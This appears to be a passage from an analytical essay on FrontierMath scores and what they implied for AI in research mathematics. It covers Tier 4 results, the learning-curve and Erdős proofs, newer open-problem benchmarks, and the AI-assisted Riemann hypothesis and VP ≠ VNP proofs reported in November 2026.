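They also undermine Burnham's estimated ceiling of 70%. By October 2025, all the runs together had solved 57% of the problems, which happens to equal the share that was sound. Some of the solved problems were probably faulty, so the models hadn't necessarily solved every sound one. Still, unless the models had earned points on about half of the faulty problems, most of the 125 that no model had solved must have been faulty. Extra attempts rarely earn points on a problem with a wrong answer key, so the gains from them shrank largely because the models were running out of problems they could get right. The estimate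 that 20% of the set was sound but out of reach was probably much too high.

### Scores on version 2 since June 2026

Version 2 was already nearly solved when it appeared. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, and that both models ran in Epoch AI's standard scaffold at maximum effort. At the start of the year, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier. OpenAI has exclusive access to the problems, so Anthropic took the lead without it.

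By September, Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2% on Tier 4, one problem more than in June, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.0%. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which solved 40 of the 41 problems (97.6%). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98% and says the model "saturates" the tier.

Astra also solved the only Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that AI models had previously looked for numerical shortcuts but that this solution was close to his own. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, since models had now solved every problem in it at least once. As henry notes, the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 opened in July 2025, and Epoch AI had written that AI might not solve some of its problems for decades.

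A single model has since matched the combined record. By late November 2026, Epoch AI listed a top Tier 4 score of 100%, although its page on GPT-5.2 doesn't name the model.

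## What the score implied for research mathematics

Research-level mathematics is the work mathematicians do to establish results that nobody has established before. It includes at least three kinds of task:

- finding the answer to a hard problem when somebody already knows it and can check it, which is practice for research more than research itself
- proving or disproving a statement that others have posed but nobody has settled
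- choosing which questions to ask, and inventing the definitions and theories needed to answer them

FrontierMath's Tiers 1–4 test only whether a model can find known answers. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) says tests like it measure "demanding prerequisites for research". Research also involves more than proving open statements, which *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced a set of ten research problems for AI, calls the last and best-specified stage. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover what his crucial lemmas (intermediate results) should say than to prove them.

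### OpenAI's argument

At launch, OpenAI argued that higher FrontierMath scores reflect better general reasoning, and that general reasoning carries over directly to scientific work such as coding, data analysis and experimental design. If both claims are true, the rise from 31.0% to 40.3% means that GPT-5.2 was a more useful research assistant than GPT-5.1. OpenAI claimed little more than that. It wrote that its models were not independent researchers and that experts still had to check their work.

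The score alone can't settle the first premise, since it is based only on final answers. The solutions are more informative. After GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on Tier 4 in January 2026, Epoch AI reported what several problem authors thought of its solutions.

Most of the mathematicians' reactions were favourable. Joel Hass, a topologist, responded to a correct answer by suggesting a harder formulation of his problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too. This is the best evidence of general reasoning in the group, since a lucky shortcut would be less likely to work twice. Dan Romik was impressed by the solution to his problem. GPT-5.2 Thinking was the first to solve Ken Ono's problem. Ono liked the solution but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour.

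Jay Pantone was more reserved. GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to two of his problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another author thought models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had to try to prove it when he met the problem in his own research, and he found that the truth was subtler.

According to a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Finding an obscure paper is a useful research skill, but it isn't what OpenAI meant by abstraction.

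The first premise therefore looks partly true. The reviews cover only a handful of problems, nearly all of which a model had solved, so they can't show how much of the rise to 40.3% came from better reasoning.

### Did the gains carry over to science?

OpenAI itself published a test of the second premise. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems in physics, chemistry and biology, and had no mathematics section. GPT-5.2 scored highest on both the Olympiad-style questions, with 77%, and the research tasks, with 25%.

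The Olympiad questions, like FrontierMath's, each have a single short answer. The research tasks are open-ended and should take a scientist at least three to five hours each, and another model, GPT-5, graded the answers on a ten-point scale. The research tasks may simply be harder, so the 52-point gap doesn't prove that the format matters.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* reports that GPT-5.2 only tied with GPT-5 on the research tasks, although GPT-5.2 used a higher effort setting. GPT-5.1 scored lower than both, at about 19%. On FrontierMath, GPT-5 had scored at most 29%, GPT-5.1 31% and GPT-5.2 40%. GPT-5.2's lead of at least 11 points over GPT-5 on FrontierMath was therefore not visible on the research tasks. There were only 60 of these tasks, so the standard error could be nearly 6 points, and GPT-5.2 may have been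 somewhat better than GPT-5.

Skill at coding, one of OpenAI's examples, doesn't closely follow skill at mathematics either. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Anthropic's Claude models have usually been better at software engineering than at mathematics, relative to their overall level. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics, while Claude Fable 5.1 led on software.

The premise holds up better in areas of science that are mostly algebra. In a physics result that OpenAI announced in February, people identified the problem, and models simplified and generalised the expressions (Anthropic, 2026). It was unclear how far this pattern would extend to less algebraic work. OpenAI's phrase "carry directly" was too strong for the evidence available in December 2025.

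### A proof about learning curves

OpenAI also offered more direct evidence, a proof by GPT-5.2 Pro of a previously unproved result. It concerns *learning curves*, which track how a statistical method's average error changes with more data. In 2019, Viering, Mey and Loog described simple cases in which, contrary to expectation, more data increases the average error. The method in those cases assumed the wrong kind of distribution, and the three researchers asked whether the error could also rise when the assumption was right.

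*The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) asked this about *maximum likelihood*, the century-old technique of choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. In the simplest unsolved case, the data follow a bell curve centred on zero, and only its variance (how spread out it is) is unknown. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance is the average of the squared observations. The error is the amount by which the estimated curve predicts new data worse than the true curve does, on a logarithmic scale. A formula in Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, gives the average error after n observations as

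½ [ψ(n/2) − ln(n/2) + n/(n − 2) − 1]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. With one or two observations the average is infinite, because the estimated variance is sometimes so close to zero that the predictions are wildly overconfident. For three, four, five and six observations the formula gives 0.82, 0.36, 0.23 and 0.16. The open problem was to prove that this decrease never reverses.

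Sellke and Yin first gave the question to an unreleased version of GPT-5.2 Pro with more thinking time. It returned a correct proof for bell curves in any number of dimensions, which was more than they had asked for. They then tested the public GPT-5.2 Pro without showing it that proof. It succeeded on its first attempt and produced the other core results after three short follow-up questions. Only the unreleased version found on its own the stronger property that each new observation helps less than the one before.

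The two researchers did not give the model a proof strategy. They prompted it to generalise, checked its proofs, edited the text and wrote the introduction. The only mathematical mistake they found that needed fixing was a reversed inequality sign, which did not affect anything later in the argument. OpenAI added that outside experts had reviewed the proof.

This result is good evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro could solve a stated open problem, and the published prompts make it better documented than most such claims. It is much weaker evidence of how often the model could do so, because OpenAI chose which result to publicise. The problem also suited the model, because once someone has the formula, the remaining task is to show that an explicit function decreases. That takes the sort of careful calculation that FrontierMath problems also require.

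### Erdős problems and First Proof

More evidence came within weeks from the hundreds of open problems left by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. On 4 January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for problem #728. Aristotle, another AI tool, translated it into the proof-checking language Lean and repaired some minor errors. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* quotes Tao as saying that the AI solved it "more or less autonomously", after some initial feedback.

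Tao was more interested in how quickly people could now write and revise a readable proof than in the solution. He warned that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that many of the easy ones had hardly been tried, so a problem open for fifty years may have received little work. He estimated that AI tools could solve only 1% to 2% of open Erdős problems with minimal human help.

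A second GPT-5.2 Pro result followed, which Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. The model's proof was rather different from earlier ones in the literature. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* also describes a database of AI attempts, including failures, 1% to 2% of which succeeded, mostly on easier problems. That rate tempers the headlines, but it can't be compared directly with 40.3%, because nobody knows how hard an open problem is or whether it has an accessible solution.

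First Proof gave a cleaner comparison in February 2026. Its ten problems came from the research of mathematicians who had solved them but not published the solutions. In the organisers' tests, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini solved two of the ten, according to Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, written by one of the problem authors. Both systems solved that author's problem with a published technique that neither cited, and the author had to track down the source.

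OpenAI tried an unreleased model on the same problems and claimed to have solved six. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) contrasts these problems with short-answer mathematics because they require a complete argument, which is hard to check without expert review.

Litt gave his own forecast in a January 2026 episode of the podcast Epoch After Hours, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*. "Jagged" means strong at some tasks and weak at others that may look no harder to a person. The word fairly described GPT-5.2, which could settle a question in statistical theory but failed on most of the First Proof problems. Nature reports that Litt found a later GPT solution, to Erdős problem #1196, "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier ones.

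### Tests made of unsolved problems

In January 2026, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Because there are no known answers, each problem has its own program, a *verifier*, that checks proposed solutions. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* states that Epoch AI alone owns the benchmark, although OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers.

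GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in its first run, in March, but that score understated what the models could do. Soon afterwards, two users, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got the same model to solve one, a 2019 conjecture by Will Brian and Paul Larson about hypergraphs, which are networks in which one link can join more than two points. Brian had placed the problem in the lowest-sounding category, "moderately interesting", and thought the solution could be published in a specialist journal. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models or settings, including ones from Google and Anthropic, could then solve it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own scaffold.

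By the end of July, AI had solved three of the benchmark's 50 problems. Epoch AI said at the time that even the most impressive AI results had come from applying known techniques. One of these was from May, when OpenAI's AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues Erdős's problems, considers that result part of a watershed.

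Bloom then picked the open Erdős problems he thought most interesting and difficult, and Epoch AI released them as FrontierMath Erdős on 1 September 2026. A model must prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean on its own, for at most $300 and within 72 hours. The format addresses Tao's earlier complaints that companies announce AI successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and rarely make clear how much people helped.

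| Model | Tier 4, version 2 | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90% | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 0 of 68 |

These results show a sharp difference between finding known answers and proving open statements. Models that had solved nearly all of Tier 4 could settle almost none of Bloom's conjectures. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Bloom chose the hardest problems he could find and a model may have a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

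With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled five of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000. One was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. For example, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 give sixteen different sums, counting the empty selection. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

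Mathematicians had begun to use the models by then. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics preprints on arXiv, the main online archive, acknowledged AI in April 2026. In August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Acknowledgements are an imperfect measure, since authors may use AI without mentioning it and customs can change. Still, the 4% figure is from four months after GPT-5.2's release, so that model doesn't seem to have changed ordinary practice very much.

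### Did the score foretell November 2026?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two Lean organisations endorsed the proof the next day. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it unreadable.

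Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also checked in Lean. The result concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The work needed to compute the determinant grows only polynomially with the size of the table, but the proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent that efficiently. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called the proof the field's most important result of the year so far.

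People had posed both problems long before, so the proofs are not examples of AI choosing questions. The boundary between proving and choosing questions is not entirely clear, though, because a long proof needs many intermediate statements, and thinking of them is the part Litt finds hardest. It is difficult to judge how much new theory the Riemann proof contains while nobody can read it.

GPT-5.2 produced neither proof, so its score could have helped predict them only as one point in a trend. The trend had some predictive value. The best public models had gone from about 10% to 40% on Tiers 1–3 in eight months, and in January 2026 Epoch AI thought it likely that AI would soon solve problems no human had solved, which proved correct almost immediately. But that forecast was about unsolved problems in general, and nobody could use a score on problems with known answers to predict whether a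 famous conjecture would take one year or twenty.

The scores were also misleading about which company would produce the major proofs. At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was far behind GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, yet the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Anthropic, which was also first with VP ≠ VNP. A test of open problems would hardly have been a better guide. Less than three months before Alpöge's announcement, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model in FrontierMath Erdős, settled none of the 68 conjectures. Newer models, more computation and, for the Riemann hypothesis, an expert guiding the search probably account for much of the difference. A run capped at $300 per problem with no human help doesn't measure the effect of any of these.
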